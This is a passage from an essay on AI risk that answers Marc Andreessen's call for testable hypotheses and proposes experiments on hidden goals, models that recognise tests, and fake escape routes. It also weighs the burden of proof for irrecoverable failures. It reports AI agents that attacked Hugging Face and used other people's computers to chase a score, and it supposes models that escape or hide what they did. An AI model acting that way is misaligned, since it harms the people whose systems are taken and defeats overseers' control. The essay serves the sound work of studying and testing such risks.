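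In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argued that people who fear an AI catastrophe are being unscientific. He asked "What is the testable hypothesis?" and what would falsify it. He complained that they usually answer that nobody can prove a catastrophe won't happen.

Anyone who wants to restrict a technology should be able to answer that question. But the claim that advanced AI will remain under control is also an untested prediction about systems that nobody has built. Andreessen argued that AI is a machine with no goals of its own and will not come alive. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did not need to be alive to use other people's computers in pursuit of a score. The attack shows that his reason for ruling out a takeover is inadequate, though it does not prove that one will happen.

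Researchers can look for evidence against both claims with the same experiments:

| Experiment | Would count against the danger | Would count against safety |
|---|---|---|
| Give copies of a model a hidden goal and ask separate teams to find it | Teams keep finding the goals as models become more capable | Teams miss more of them in each generation |
| Suppress a model's internal signs of recognising a test | Its behaviour hardly changes | It misbehaves much more |
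| Predict a new model's behaviour from weaker ones before training it | The predictions hold for several generations | They fail when the model gains an important new ability |
| Offer a fake escape route to a model too weak to use a real one | It leaves the route alone, even when escaping would help with its task | It takes the route or tries to hide that it did |

A good result is evidence that a model is safe only if a dangerous model would have been less likely than a safe one to produce it. Suppose someone thinks a model is equally likely to be dangerous or safe, and that a safe model would pass a certain audit nine times in ten and a dangerous one six times in ten. A pass lowers the chance of danger from 50 to 40 per cent. Passing five such audits lowers it to about 12 per cent if the audits are independent, but only slightly below 40 per cent if they share a blind spot.

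Evidence of this kind can accumulate before any failure in use, which premise 3 leaves out. It cannot fully settle how an AI able to overpower people would behave, so someone still has to carry the burden of proof. When people can repair a fault, it is reasonable to let a developer proceed until others find a problem, because waiting also has drawbacks. But if a failure would be irrecoverable, there is good reason to make the developer show that the system is safe, because the people at risk could not correct a mistaken release, while a developer can usually correct a mistaken delay.

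OpenAI has accepted part of this burden. Writing for the company in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) says that nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement "unless and until it can be done safely", and that developers should have to demonstrate effective safeguards against misaligned behaviour. Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Outsiders can hold Anthropic to that promise only if it states in advance which results would lead it to stop.
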